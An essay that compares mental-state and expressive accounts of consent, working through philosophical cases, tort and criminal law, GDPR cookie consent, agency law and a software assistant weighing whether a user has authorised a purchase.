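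Defenders of the mental-state view will say this is harmless, because Paul had every reason to think he had permission and nobody should blame him. But a blameless person can owe compensation, so he may still have to pay. Suppose Ruth and Paul have agreed that she will pay for any accidental damage while he has the car with her permission, and a stone cracks the windscreen. Ruth owes the bill if this happens at 9:35, but Paul seems to owe it if it happens at 9:25. Only Ruth knows what she was thinking at 9:25, and she has a financial reason to misremember it. Paul could have protected himself only by ringing her every few minutes or refusing the loan.

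On Bolinger's proposal, Paul had permission all morning, because Ruth never cancelled what she had told him.

Renzo considers a related worry, that a person might silently decide to consent and then change her mind before telling anyone. He replies that this is no special problem for the mental-state view, since she could just as easily change her mind straight after telling someone. That is true, but it leaves out Paul's reliance on what Ruth said, which is what makes his case uncomfortable. Once she has told him he can have the car, it seems fair to expect her to tell him if that no longer holds. If she had never told him, he would have had nothing to rely on.

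Defenders could say that consent can be silent but its withdrawal can't. They have a reason to if they argue that consent, unlike a promise, only removes a duty. Withdrawing consent puts a duty back, so if duties need communicating, withdrawal does too. In a footnote, Manson compares the power to withdraw consent with the power to command, since both put another person under an obligation. But a defender who accepted this would have to say that Paul still has Ruth's consent at 9:25, when she is thinking that he shouldn't have the car. Consent would then no longer be just a state of mind. The defender could reply that Ruth creates no new duty by changing her mind, because her general claim to the car never went away. She made an exception for Paul, and it lasts only as long as she wants it to. This reply keeps the view consistent, but it still leaves Paul paying for the windscreen.

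Renzo offers more help by limiting what a change of mind can do. In his view, people cannot give or withdraw consent after the event. If Ruth finds the fuel tank empty at ten and wishes she had never lent the car, Paul has not wronged her by driving it between 9:05 and 9:20. Renzo also holds that people who deliberately mislead others forfeit their claims, and he applies this rule to withdrawal. If Ruth had been holding her phone at 9:20 and had decided to let Paul go on believing he had permission so that she could complain later, she would have forfeited her claim. But in the bath she wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so protecting Paul there requires a broader rule, under which people can lose a claim by carelessly failing to correct what they said. Renzo doesn't say whether forfeiture extends that far.

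A broader rule would need limits, because silent withdrawal looks very different when the permission concerns someone's body. Suppose a woman agrees to sex and a few minutes later wants it to stop, but she is too frightened to speak or move. Her partner has not threatened her and doesn't notice any change. Ferzan's view implies that he wrongs her from the moment she decides against it, just as someone wrongs the man who wakes to unwanted sex and panics. Many people who found it absurd that Paul could wrong Ruth without knowing it will agree with Ferzan here. Bolinger's proposal handles the case less well, because the woman has communicated consent and has not cancelled it. Bolinger could say that an attentive partner would notice her stiffening or going quiet, and that this evidence undermines his permission. But if the woman hides her distress well, the proposal seems to imply that he doesn't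 wrong her.

The relevant difference between the two cases is probably how easily each woman could have spoken up. Ruth could have kept her phone within reach or made up her mind before lending the car. The frightened woman would have had to overcome her fear to speak. A condition like Bolinger's limit on burdensome signals could govern how long an earlier "yes" continues to count. With that condition, a defender of the mental-state view could say that Ruth lost her complaint against Paul and the frightened woman kept hers.

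### An insincere yes and an insincere no

Ruth meant what she said at nine. People can also say yes without meaning it at any point. Manson argues that this causes trouble for the mental-state view because of two claims that its defenders must accept:

- **Completeness.** A person completes the change in what others may do by an act within her mind.
- **Independence.** The act in her mind and the behaviour that normally expresses it can each occur without the other.

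If both are true, someone can say yes without consenting and say no while consenting. Manson gives an example of each.

In the case he calls BOSS, a woman has bought a vintage Triumph Bonneville motorbike that she believes doesn't work. Her boss asks to take it for a ride. She would refuse if she thought the bike would start. Since she thinks it won't, she sees no need to give up her objection, but she says "Sure, no problem" to win favour, planning to act surprised when nothing happens. The bike starts, and the boss rides it. It is hard to believe that the boss wrongs her, yet on the mental-state view she didn't consent, because she never made the inner choice.

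SUITOR reverses this. A woman very much wants a suitor to kiss her hand, and has given up any objection to his doing so. When he asks, she notices that a much wealthier admirer is watching. To keep the admirer's interest, she says "No, you may not", intending to tell the suitor the truth once the admirer is out of earshot. The suitor kisses her hand anyway. Manson thinks the suitor wrongs her by going against an explicit refusal, whereas the mental-state view implies that he is to blame but doesn't wrong her.

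A reviewer of Manson's article thought that defenders could deal with both cases. They can accept the verdict about SUITOR. In BOSS, the reviewer suggested, the woman does consent, on the condition that the bike works. She is like someone who bets on a horse after a false assurance that it will win, and who can't complain when it loses because she took a gamble.

Manson replies with a version of the case in which the woman has disabled the bike herself so that she can make the offer safely. It would be very odd to describe her as thinking "I give up my objection if it is working" when her plan depends on it not working. He adds that the comparison with gambling supports his own view, because a person who places a bet insincerely still owes the money if she loses, and someone who bets only in her head hasn't bet at all.

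A woman who sabotages her own motorbike before offering a ride has not agreed to let anyone ride it, on any condition, so her case defeats the idea of conditional consent. The point about gambling is weaker, because a bet is an agreement between at least two people, and defenders of the mental-state view deny that consent is an agreement.

Defenders can give a better answer to BOSS by saying that the woman never consented but forfeited her right to complain by deliberately misleading her boss. Renzo's rule gives this result, and Ferzan defends a similar idea in *The Bluff* (2017). She starts with self-defence, where an attacker forfeits his right not to be hurt in response. On leading accounts, someone who only pretends to attack keeps that right because he poses no threat. Ferzan argues that people do alter their rights and duties through insincere acts, including when they culpably make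 someone else believe that they have exercised a normative power, as the woman with the motorbike does.

This gives the right verdict, but the defenders must concede that words can do more than provide evidence, even if what they do isn't called consent. The boss is free to ride the bike because of what the woman said, although she never made the choice. Bolinger makes a similar complaint about theorists who distinguish consenting from doing whatever gives other people permission. If people can receive permission without anyone's consenting, she argues, consent is no longer necessary for the permissions it was supposed to explain. The defenders can answer that forfeiture is a familiar way of losing rights and that they need it anyway to explain self-defence. If I attack someone, I lose my claim against being pushed away, and nobody thinks I have consented to the push.

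Forfeiture doesn't help with SUITOR, because it takes rights away and the suitor's critics want to say that the woman still has hers. But she presumably objects to being kissed at that moment, because a kiss would spoil her plan while the wealthy admirer is watching. She has decided that the suitor may kiss her hand once the other man has gone. On that description, the suitor does something she has not allowed, and the mental-state view implies, as Manson holds, that he wrongs her. Manson stipulates that she has given up her objection to the kiss, but that is hard to reconcile with her reason for saying no.

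The case would test the view properly only if the woman were content for him to kiss her hand right then, despite what she has said. Defenders would then have to say that he does not violate the right she gave up, as they do about Sue and Sam. They could add that by saying no she gave him another reason to keep away, much as a person can tell a guest not to come before six without caring much when he comes. Going against her instruction might itself wrong her. That seems the most plausible reply, but it is close to Keiser's idea of two separate duties.

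Ferzan takes real examples of mismatches between words and will from Westen's book. Burnham, whose husband forced her to work as a prostitute, expressed consent without giving it inwardly. An inmate in a New York jail complained that another prisoner, Bink, was forcing him into sexual acts, but he turned down protection and asked the police to watch the next incident instead. Ferzan says that he outwardly refused Bink but inwardly assented, and that he did not feel wronged. Her description of Burnham is convincing, but her description of the inmate is doubtful. He may have chosen to go through with the act so that the police could catch Bink, and still have objected to it strongly. On Alexander's account, consent requires waiving one's objection, so the inmate may not have consented.

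### An outstretched arm

The example of the immigrant who held out her arm and was vaccinated by a doctor comes from a real case, *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, which reached the Massachusetts courts in 1891. The other new arrivals in her line were getting vaccinated against smallpox, and the doctor had no reasonable basis for thinking that she was unwilling.

Hurd admits that her view, that the doctor was excused but not justified, is a minority position. In many jurisdictions, and under the Model Penal Code's rule on self-defence, a mistaken belief can justify an act. Hurd thinks this confuses justification with excuse, since the law can acquit the doctor just as well by excusing him.

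O'Brien and the owner of the motorbike both gave outward signs of consent without making the inner choice, yet most people will judge them differently. Defenders of the mental-state view can explain why if they accept forfeiture. The owner forfeited her complaint by setting out to deceive her boss, but O'Brien, who deceived nobody, kept hers. Manson can also distinguish the cases, because the owner intended her boss to take her words as permission, and O'Brien had no such intention when she held out her arm.

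This case is harder for Bolinger, because she accepts that Adele can bid by accident at the silent auction. If holding out an arm in that line generally communicated agreement to a vaccination, O'Brien would seem to have consented by accident too. Bolinger can answer that accidental consent should be much harder to give when a needle is involved, and that the doctor could easily have asked. Whether her limits would have protected O'Brien depends on how well people just off a ship could be expected to know what the gesture meant.

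### Can defenders accept these results?

Silent withdrawal is the strongest objection to the mental-state view. The scarf case undermines only an analogy that the view's defenders don't need. They can explain BOSS by appealing to forfeiture, and O'Brien's case, if anything, supports the idea that consent requires an inner choice. In SUITOR the man ignored a refusal, so even those who deny that he violated the woman's right can blame him. But Paul asked for the car, got a sincere answer and acted on it, and the mental-state view still implies that he wronged Ruth because she silently changed her mind in the bath.

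The defenders can accept that result, since they have always allowed that a blameless person can violate someone's rights, and they should accept it in the case of the frightened woman. For cars and other property, they would do better to say that Ruth loses her complaint if she could easily have told Paul she had changed her mind and didn't. Opponents who think that consent requires an outward act as well as an inner choice have a similar problem, because they must say whether the choice has to last. If it does, Paul wrongs Ruth on their view too. If it only has to be there at the start, the frightened woman can't complain that she was touched without her consent.

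A rule that makes Ruth responsible for correcting what she told Paul gives her words a moral effect of their own. Alexander's account leaves out this effect because it treats outward signs as mere evidence. But the rule applies only to someone who has said or done something for another person to rely on. A person who consents secretly has said nothing that she would need to correct, and her silent decision to allow an act can still release the other person from his duty.

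## Unexpressed willingness in the law

On paper, American tort law treats a silent decision much as Alexander and Ferzan do. Tort law covers wrongs for which one person can sue another, such as battery and trespass, and American judges have made most of it case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, sums up their decisions in books called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons quotes the second Restatement of torts, which defines consent as "willingness in fact for conduct to occur" and says a person can consent without communicating her willingness to the one who acts.

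European data protection law has the opposite rule, as does the law on when one person can act on another's behalf. Criminal codes differ on this point.

### Tonsils and a swimming pool

Ferzan cites two illustrations from the second Restatement to support her view. In one, a patient agrees to an operation on his nose. He also wants the surgeon to take out his tonsils, which have been troubling him, but forgets to say so. The surgeon removes them anyway while the patient is unconscious. The surgeon is not liable, because the patient was in fact willing. In the other, a man tells a neighbour that he is glad for everyone nearby to use his swimming pool. Another neighbour, who hasn't heard this, swims there, and a court may find that the owner consented.

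The owner of the pool told somebody, as Jane did when she asked Ken to invite Jim to her party, so his case counts only against a requirement that the message reach the person who acts. The patient's case is a better test because he told nobody, but it isn't clear that he decided the surgeon could go ahead without being asked. If he forgot to ask for the second operation, he had presumably meant to ask for it, which is a different choice.

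Simons finds the tonsil example troubling because doctors would have less incentive to obtain proper consent if a patient's unspoken wishes could excuse them. He still defends the general rule, with two examples of his own. Harry, an escape artist, announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. Penn, an envious magician who doesn't know about the announcement, happens to come by and punches him. In the second example, Bob confides to his best friend at a party that he would love to kiss Aya but is afraid to make a move. Aya, who hasn't heard this, kisses him on a dare before he can react. Simons thinks that Penn and Aya are both culpable but that neither is liable for battery.

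Harry made a public announcement, so he resembles the owner of the pool. Bob said only that he wanted to kiss Aya, and people can want something without agreeing to it. Simons himself thinks consent is best understood as a decision to permit something rather than a passing attitude, and by that standard Bob may not have consented.

Another of Simons's cases suggests a limit on silent consent. At a costume party, a man gropes a masked woman he takes for a stranger. She is his girlfriend, and she recognises him and doesn't mind, but she is very upset when she later learns that he hadn't recognised her. Simons thinks she could quite possibly recover damages, because her consent rested on a fundamental mistake. The same reasoning could apply to someone who silently lets another person go ahead because she assumes he has sensed that she is willing. If he never cared whether she was, she may be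 able to say that she didn't consent to what he was doing.

No court seems to have decided a case of this kind. Ferzan acknowledges that the notes to the second Restatement mention no reported cases of unexpressed consent, and Simons looked for some and found none. Simons points out that a claim to have been willing is seldom convincing unless the person told someone. People who were willing also have little reason to sue.

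The rule on silent consent is therefore the drafters' statement of principle, not a summary of judges' decisions, so it supports Ferzan less than it first appears to. Simons, who led the drafting of the third Restatement, also holds the mental-state view, and he thanks Alexander, Ferzan and Westen for advice on his paper. But the rule can't have come from them, since it was in the second Restatement decades before they began writing about consent.

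### The third Restatement

The Institute has kept the rule. A 2015 draft of the third Restatement provided that actual consent "need not be communicated to the actor to be effective". The draft of the main consent provisions that members approved in 2019 includes a comment headed "Actual consent does not require communication of willingness to the actor", according to the contents list in the American Law Institute's *Torts*. Members approved the whole project in May 2021, and the finished volume came out in April 2026, as the American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026) announced.

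The new Restatement separates several things that courts have often lumped together as "implied consent". Under the section reproduced in The ALI Adviser's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, any of the following protects a defendant:

- **Actual consent.** The person was willing.
- **Apparent consent.** The defendant reasonably believed that she was willing, whether or not she was.
- **Presumed consent.** She had made no decision, but the defendant was justified in going ahead and had no reason to think she would have refused.
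- **The emergency doctrine.** The defendant acted to protect her life or health when there was no time to ask.

Simons builds on these categories in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law* (2026), whose abstract appears on LexBlog. He treats emergencies as a narrow form of presumed consent and would abolish "constructive" consent, a fiction courts have occasionally used to find consent even when the plaintiff objected.

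To distinguish actual from apparent consent, Simons imagines giving the plaintiff a reliable truth serum and asking whether she was willing at the time. If she says yes, she actually consented. If she says no, the defendant can rely only on apparent consent, meaning that she reasonably appeared to him to be willing. Simons accepts that such a defendant has still wronged her in an objective sense, but the law doesn't hold him liable.

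Apparent consent makes the case in which Ruth changes her mind in the bath much less troubling. A court that applied the Restatement's approach to a dispute over a car would reject her claim against Paul, because he reasonably believed he still had permission. The Restatement covers only wrongs such as battery and false imprisonment, but its drafters expect the same principles, with some changes, to be useful for property.

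Some courts protect a defendant who made a reasonable mistake only if the plaintiff's own words or conduct caused it. Bolinger's proposal is close to this. It protects the flatmate who was told she could take the car, but not the surgeon who relied on a mistaken form. Simons favours the broader rule that most courts follow, which protects a reasonable mistake even if the plaintiff did not cause it. For example, Dana arrives at a dark party and hugs a stranger she mistakes for her wife, because the woman has the same height, hair and green dress. Simons would excuse Dana if her mistake was reasonable, even though the stranger did nothing to mislead her.

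Presumed consent goes further, since it applies even when the defendant knows that the other person hasn't decided anything. A camper puts a sleeping bag over a companion who is asleep and shivering by the fire. A woman in a cinema taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask her to turn off her phone, and accidentally aggravates an old injury. Simons would hold neither the camper nor the woman liable. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, was stricter. He would rely on a person's disposition to agree only when the evidence for it was overwhelming, there was no chance to ask, and the act would avert serious harm. The tap on the shoulder doesn't meet the last condition.

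The sleeping camper has made no choice, so this isn't secret consent. Simons observes that if a disposition to agree were enough for actual consent, people could consent while unconscious.

Section 18(b) of the third Restatement, which concerns sexual acts, fits badly with the idea that consent is only a state of mind. Under it, if a person communicates by words or conduct that she is unwilling and the other person goes ahead, she "has not consented to the act". Sue communicated unwillingness when she resisted Sam while secretly welcoming his advances. On its face, the section means that she didn't consent, whereas Alexander, Hurd and Westen concluded that she did.

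The seriousness of the conflict depends on how strictly courts apply the section. *A Negligence Claim for Rape*, an article by one of the Restatement's reporters and one of its advisers, distinguishes a strong version of the rule from a weak one. Under the strong version, a "no" settles the matter, and the defendant can't introduce earlier or simultaneous evidence that the plaintiff was willing. Under the weak version, a "no" is enough to get her case to a jury, but he can still offer such evidence. The article reads the section's text as the strong version but finds that most of the decisions cited for it support the weak one. The weak version is compatible with the mental-state view because it treats a refusal as evidence. If courts adopt the strong version, a person's private willingness will be fully effective if she stays silent but will have no effect if she says "no."

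### Susan, Mark and the choice of a definition

Deciding whether to punish someone under criminal law is different from deciding whether a plaintiff should win damages. In a note published by The ALI Adviser, the third Restatement's drafters said they didn't expect tort law and criminal law to define consent the same way, because criminal penalties are much harsher.

Criminal codes also differ. In Canada, Westen explains, consent to sex is a choice that a person experiences in her mind. Minnesota's statute requires "words or overt actions" that indicate agreement. Westen compares these approaches using two hypothetical cases adapted from *Burnham* and *Bink*.

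Susan's boyfriend beats her and threatens worse unless she brings in a passer-by and performs oral sex on him. She hides her fear so well that the passer-by thinks she is attracted to him. Mark's partner, a former detective, has tortured him into sex and plans to do it again the next night. The police tell Mark that juries rarely convict without injuries or a videotape, so he has surveillance equipment installed in the house and promises to call for help if he wants it. He considers calling but decides to go through with the sex, pretending to be terrified.

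| | If consent is an attitude | If consent is an expression |
|---|---|---|
| Susan's boyfriend | Guilty of rape | Guilty of rape |
| The passer-by | Not guilty, provided the law excuses his mistake | Not guilty |
| Mark's partner | Guilty of attempted rape | Guilty of rape |

Only the verdict on Mark's partner changes. Ferzan reports that in the real *Bink* case, the court found that the inmate's inward assent prevented a rape conviction. The result is perverse from the victim's side, because Mark goes through with the sex to prove that his partner is a rapist, and doing so makes his partner guilty of something less than rape.

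Westen would let legislatures choose either definition because they may have different aims in punishing rape. He distinguishes the main harm of rape, being subjected to sex one hasn't freely chosen, from the indignity of having one's right to choose treated with contempt. Mark suffers only the indignity. If a legislature thinks results should affect punishment, as they do when the law distinguishes murder from attempted murder, it should define consent as an attitude. If it thinks only the offender's conduct and blame should matter, it can follow the law of larceny, under which a thief who takes property meaning to keep it is guilty even if the owner gets it back.

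This explains why the codes differ, but it is less helpful about someone like Sid, because Westen describes the indignity in two ways that give different answers about Sid. Westen says a man inflicts it if he has sex with a woman when he knows or should know that she doesn't want to, and Sid correctly believes that Sara does. But Westen also says a man inflicts it if he goes ahead without any expression that would reasonably lead him to think she is willing, and Sara has expressed nothing. The first description supports punishing people who ignore the evidence, but only the second supports requiring an expression.

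Ferzan objects to statutes that require willingness to be expressed because they can convict a person who reasonably believed that his partner was willing. They may also put someone who knew his partner was unwilling in the same category as someone who was merely careless. As a compromise, Ferzan suggests that such a statute should allow a defence for anyone who honestly, and perhaps also reasonably, believed that the other person had decided to allow the sex. Sid could use that defence if he had good enough reasons for trusting Sara's silence.

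The American Law Institute had the same argument when it revised the sexual offences in its Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that states can adopt or adapt. One version it discussed in 2015 would have made sex without an affirmative "yes", in words or conduct, a misdemeanour. The members instead defined consent as a person's willingness to engage in a specific sexual act. Willingness can be express, or a court can infer it from what the person did and didn't do in the circumstances. Like the tort rule, this wording treats behaviour as evidence of consent rather than consent itself. The Institute adopted the revised provisions in 2022, but they have no legal force in a state until its legislature enacts them.

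### The constable in the copse

Criminal courts have had to decide whether a justification protects someone who doesn't know about it. In *R v Dadson* (1850), an English constable named Dadson was guarding a copse from which people had been stealing wood. He saw a man leave with some, shouted at him to stop, and shot him in the leg when he ran. At the time, a constable could shoot an escaping felon if there was no other way to stop him. Stealing wood was a felony only for someone with previous convictions for it. The man had such convictions, but Dadson didn't know that. The judges upheld Dadson's conviction for the shooting because he was unaware of the fact that would have justified it.

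If consent worked like Dadson's justification, nobody could rely on consent he didn't know about, and Hurd's reckless man would be guilty of rape, not just attempted rape. Defenders of the mental-state view can reply that consent usually works differently. Dadson had done something the law prohibits, wounding a man, and needed a justification for it. In most modern definitions of rape, however, the prosecution has to prove the absence of consent as part of the offence, so if the woman consented, the prohibited act never took place.

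Vera Bergelson, in an article that Ferzan cites, uses a similar distinction to argue that the rule should vary with the act. She thinks sex is morally neutral in itself, so an inner attitude is enough to make it lawful. A battery harms someone and requires a justification, so the person who inflicts it must know about the consent, which in practice means the other person must have expressed it. On this view, Penn would be guilty of battery for punching Harry, but Aya might not be guilty of anything for kissing Bob.

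It is odd that a punch should require more communication than sex. A more serious difficulty comes from Michelle Madden Dempsey and Jonathan Herring, who argue that sexual penetration also needs a positive justification because it carries risks of injury, disease and pregnancy. If they are right, Bergelson's distinction would lead to the opposite result for most sexual offences. Ferzan replies that once a person has consented, any remaining question is about the injuries, not about whether the act violated that person's autonomy. This seems right, but it assumes that silent consent is enough to prevent a violation of autonomy, which her opponents deny.

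### Sex because of consent

In *Consent & Causation*, McJunkin (2026) proposes that consent should exonerate someone only if the sex happened *because* of it, whether or not the law treats consent as a defence. He observes that most American rape statutes make the absence of consent an "attendant circumstance", a fact that must be present but needn't have any causal connection with what the defendant did. Under those statutes, the existence of consent is enough to exonerate the defendant.

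He arrives at this by comparing consent with the law of proximate cause, which decides whether a person is responsible for a result. When one person threatens or deceives another into doing something, the law generally attributes the result to the first. Yet American courts have found valid consent to sex obtained through threats or serious fraud. If a doctor persuades a patient that sex is part of her treatment, he would be responsible for it under the rules on causation but may go free under the rules on consent.

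McJunkin gives three reasons for his proposal. A person controls her sexual life only if her choices affect what happens. Consent is supposed to change someone else's reasons, which it can do only if it motivates that person. And good sex is mutual, in that each person responds to the other's active consent.

Secret consent fails on the second and third of these reasons. Nobody can be motivated by a decision he knows nothing about, so his partner's silent choice isn't why a man who goes ahead out of indifference acts. Whether secret consent fails on the first reason is less clear. If Sara would have refused had she been unwilling, and Sid would then have stopped, her decision affected whether they had sex, even though she told him nothing. Renzo's test for defective consent depends on almost the same condition.

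Sid still might not be guilty of rape. McJunkin would redefine the crime as causing sex by particular prohibited means, such as force or fraud, and treat consent as exonerating when it is the proximate cause of the sex. Sid uses none of those means, so he may not need Sara's consent to exonerate him. The proposal would therefore deny that secret consent exonerates, but would sometimes reach the same verdict as the mental-state view for a different reason.

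McJunkin's proposal also affects openly expressed consent. In Healey's example, Ted doesn't think Mary's consent matters to what he may do. Suppose she says yes and means it, but he would have gone ahead whatever she said. Her "yes" doesn't motivate him, so on a strict reading of the proposal it can't exonerate him. Healey might welcome this, since he thinks Ted should be guided by Mary's consent. But it would make the effect of sincere, spoken permission depend on the other person's private motives, which the consenter can't see or control. Critics have often made a similar complaint about the mental-state view, which makes consent depend on the consenter's private state of mind.

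### Boxes, browsers and agents

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent to the use of personal data requires an unambiguous indication of a person's wishes "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". A company that relies on consent must also be able to show that the person gave it. Someone who has privately decided to let a website track her has not consented until she says so or does something that clearly shows it.

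The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in its 2019 *Planet49* ruling. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry form included a pre-ticked box agreeing to tracking cookies, which people had to untick if they objected. A federation of German consumer organisations sued. The court held that leaving the box alone was not valid consent, because an "indication" of someone's wishes suggests that she actively does something. It also seemed practically impossible to tell whether a user who left the tick in place had agreed to the cookies, or had even noticed the box.

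Another reason to require action resembles Simons's worry about doctors. Website operators profit from data and design their own forms, so if silence could count as agreement, they would have an incentive to make the box easy to miss. Even without consent, the GDPR permits some uses of data on other grounds, such as performing a contract or protecting someone's life. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people record their choices once, in a browser that would pass them on to websites automatically. This would reduce clicking, but choosing a setting is still an outward act.

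The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also disregards secret willingness. Suppose Ruth asks Paul to sell her car for at least £4,000. Privately she would accept £3,000, and Paul sells it for that amount. Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement of agency (2006), Paul has actual authority only if he reasonably believes that Ruth wishes him to act as he does, and his belief must accord with what she has conveyed to him by words or conduct. She has conveyed a minimum of £4,000, so her private willingness to accept less gives him no authority, even if she can prove it later.

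Ruth can make the sale binding by ratifying it, which means accepting it afterwards as if she had authorised it. She has to show this acceptance outwardly too. Tort law also differs on acceptance after the fact. A comment in the third Restatement of Torts is headed "Actual consent does not extend to past conduct".

Agency law also has a rule about changing one's mind that would have helped Paul during Ruth's bath. If a principal revokes her agent's authority, the agent keeps that authority until he has notice of the revocation.

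### What the legal rules are evidence of

Ferzan thinks laws that require consent to be expressed are protective rules that depart from what consent really is, just as an age of consent is a rough substitute for judging each young person's maturity. On her view, the GDPR and Minnesota's statute concern what people can prove or what is safest to require.

If Simons's truth serum could prove beyond doubt that a person had been willing, that would settle the question of actual consent in tort law, at least where she had not said no. Such proof would not be enough in data protection or agency. A user who truthfully swore that she had read the pre-ticked box and been happy with it would still not have given the indication that the GDPR requires, and Paul would still lack actual authority to sell the car for £3,000. In those areas the law makes the outward act part of consent or authority, even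 if lawmakers chose to do so partly because minds are hard to read.

That doesn't refute Ferzan, who can say that the law has built a protective rule into its definition of consent. But her opponents can likewise say that the tort rule is a policy about when to award damages, and that courts refuse to compensate a willing plaintiff because she has suffered little, not because she consented. Ferzan points out that the second Restatement treats the tonsil patient as having consented, rather than as having suffered no harm. She is right about the wording, but it is hard to put much weight on it when no court is known to have needed the rule.

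Agency can be explained without giving up the mental-state view. An agent can commit his principal to contracts and so give her new duties, which makes authority more like a promise than like permission to cross a lawn. Simons makes a similar point about contract law, where he thinks it may make sense to require communication because people need to rely on the public terms of an agreement. This explanation doesn't work for the GDPR, because someone who agrees to tracking takes on no duties and merely lets a company do something it otherwise could not.

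That difference is better explained by when each law applies. In a tort case, a judge decides after the event whether the plaintiff has a grievance against the defendant, and her actual willingness is an obvious reason to think she hasn't. The GDPR sets out what a company must have before it starts processing people's data, and the company may be dealing with thousands of people whose minds it can't inspect. Someone who is certain that Ruth's silent decision releases Paul from his duty could still want that kind of rule for Planet49.

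## Inferring willingness: what must be inferred, and how much evidence is enough

Planet49 could have left its box empty and waited for users to tick it. People often go ahead without waiting for an answer because they think they already know it, and software acting on someone's behalf can do the same. Both then rely on evidence about another person's mind, so it matters what that evidence has to show.

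Suppose Nina is in a meeting the day before a long flight, and the airline offers her a seat with more legroom for $40. She hasn't seen the offer, but the software assistant that manages her bookings has access to it and can either charge her card for the seat now or message her first. Its records show that she has accepted nearly every similar upgrade.

### A choice and a disposition to agree

On the mental-state view, buying the seat respects Nina's rights only if she has already chosen to allow it. Her records are good evidence that she would say yes if the assistant asked. But she can be disposed to agree without having made that choice, for example while she is thinking about her meeting or asleep.

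It doesn't even follow that she would be happy for the assistant to go ahead. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, borrows a case from Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who is away from his office. He would gladly lend his book to anyone who asked, but would resent someone taking it without asking. A person could correctly predict that he would say yes if asked, and still be wrong to think he wouldn't mind them taking the book.

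Enoch also describes a roughly opposite case. A patient deeply wants a blood transfusion because she wants to live, but she believes her religion forbids her to consent to one, though not necessarily to receive one, so she would never say yes. Both people care about the act of agreeing as well as what they would be agreeing to, so we can't reliably infer what they would welcome from what they would say.

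A person can show that she has made a choice without saying so. Simons calls this inferred consent and treats it as a form of actual consent. When a patient visits her doctor for an annual check-up, for example, the doctor can infer that she is willing to have the usual examination. Simons also cites a board meeting at which the chair proposes to meet again next Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the chair can conclude that they all agree. Silence is good evidence there because the members have heard the proposal and can easily reject it. Nina's silence isn't evidence that she consents, because she hasn't heard about the seat.

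### Choices made in advance

Suppose that last month Nina thought about small travel costs and decided that "anything under $50 is fine". That could make her willingness a choice rather than only a disposition, because a choice can cover acts that the person never considers one by one. The escape artist in Simons's example permitted a punch from anyone who turned up, and the owner of the swimming pool permitted all his neighbours to swim, so neither had to make a new decision about the person who came.

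A choice can also cover a time when the person cannot make one. In the University of Oxford interview, Ferzan mentions a version of her alarm-clock case in which the man emails the woman the night before to say he would like her to wake him that way. He has therefore already decided when she begins while he is asleep.

With a standing rule like Nina's, the assistant still has to infer that she adopted the rule, that it covers this seat upgrade, and that she hasn't since dropped it. Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that she adopted the rule. If she did, it is 90% likely to cover the upgrade, and if it does, it is 95% likely to still be in force. The chance that she has allowed this purchase is then only about 81%.

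The scope of the rule is probably the hardest of these to judge. Nina might have meant $50 for each purchase or for the whole trip. If the assistant bought twelve upgrades at $49 each, it would follow her words but probably not her decision. A rule is also different from a habit. Someone who always pays for small comforts may never have decided to let anyone else buy them with her money.

The difference affects how to read an example from Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent*, which Ichikawa (2022) recounts in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. An anarchist is willing to let other people use her property but has never said so. A joyrider breaks into her car, drives it around and returns it. Dougherty uses the case to show that private willingness isn't enough for consent.

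A defender of the mental-state view should ask what "willing" means here. If the anarchist has decided that anyone may use her things, the joyrider doesn't violate her rights by driving the car, though she may not have agreed to a break-in. If she is just easy-going and would say yes to anybody who asked, she hasn't decided anything, so on the mental-state view, as on Dougherty's, she didn't consent.

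Nina could also adopt a rule that the assistant may buy whatever she would agree to if it asked. Her disposition to agree would then matter because she had chosen that rule, and evidence that she would say yes to a purchase would also be evidence that the rule covered it. But the assistant would still need grounds for thinking that she had adopted such a rule.

### What a hypothetical yes can justify

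Some people think a disposition to agree matters morally even when the person has made no choice. The usual example is an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if she were awake. Enoch defends this idea, within limits, against two objections.

One objection is that a person has to exercise a power for it to have any effect. Water that would have been there in other circumstances does nothing for someone who is thirsty now, and consent that a patient would have given seems just as useless. The other objection, which Enoch calls the Transitivity Argument, runs as follows in the patient's case:

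1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of her own reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the patient's reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

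Enoch grants the first four steps but denies that the last one follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Several physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, and if any of them would have the same effect on a living thing, "it is soluble" explains the effect better than a description of one structure. In the same way, it may not matter whether the patient would consent because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If any of these reasons would be enough, the fact that she would consent better explains why the doctor may treat her.

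That reply only shows that hypothetical consent could matter. To show that it does, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the patient who fears needles, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. The Christian Scientist's refusal would express a commitment central to her life, while the other patient may see his fear as a nuisance he would like to be rid of.

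So even on Enoch's account, one has to predict someone's answer and also know whether it would reflect commitments that she identifies with. The answer and the commitments can conflict. For example, an unconscious Christian Scientist may be committed to refusing a transfusion, but would lose his nerve and ask for it if he were awake. Enoch admits that he doesn't know what to say about that patient.

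Enoch then separates two concerns people have in mind when they talk about autonomy. Non-alienation means living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the final say. Suppose his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at risk, but if he insists and she still refuses, she fails to respect his sovereignty over his dinner. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation but can never serve sovereignty, which depends on the decision a person actually makes. He thinks sovereignty is what matters most in sex, which would explain why it isn't enough that someone would have said yes if asked.

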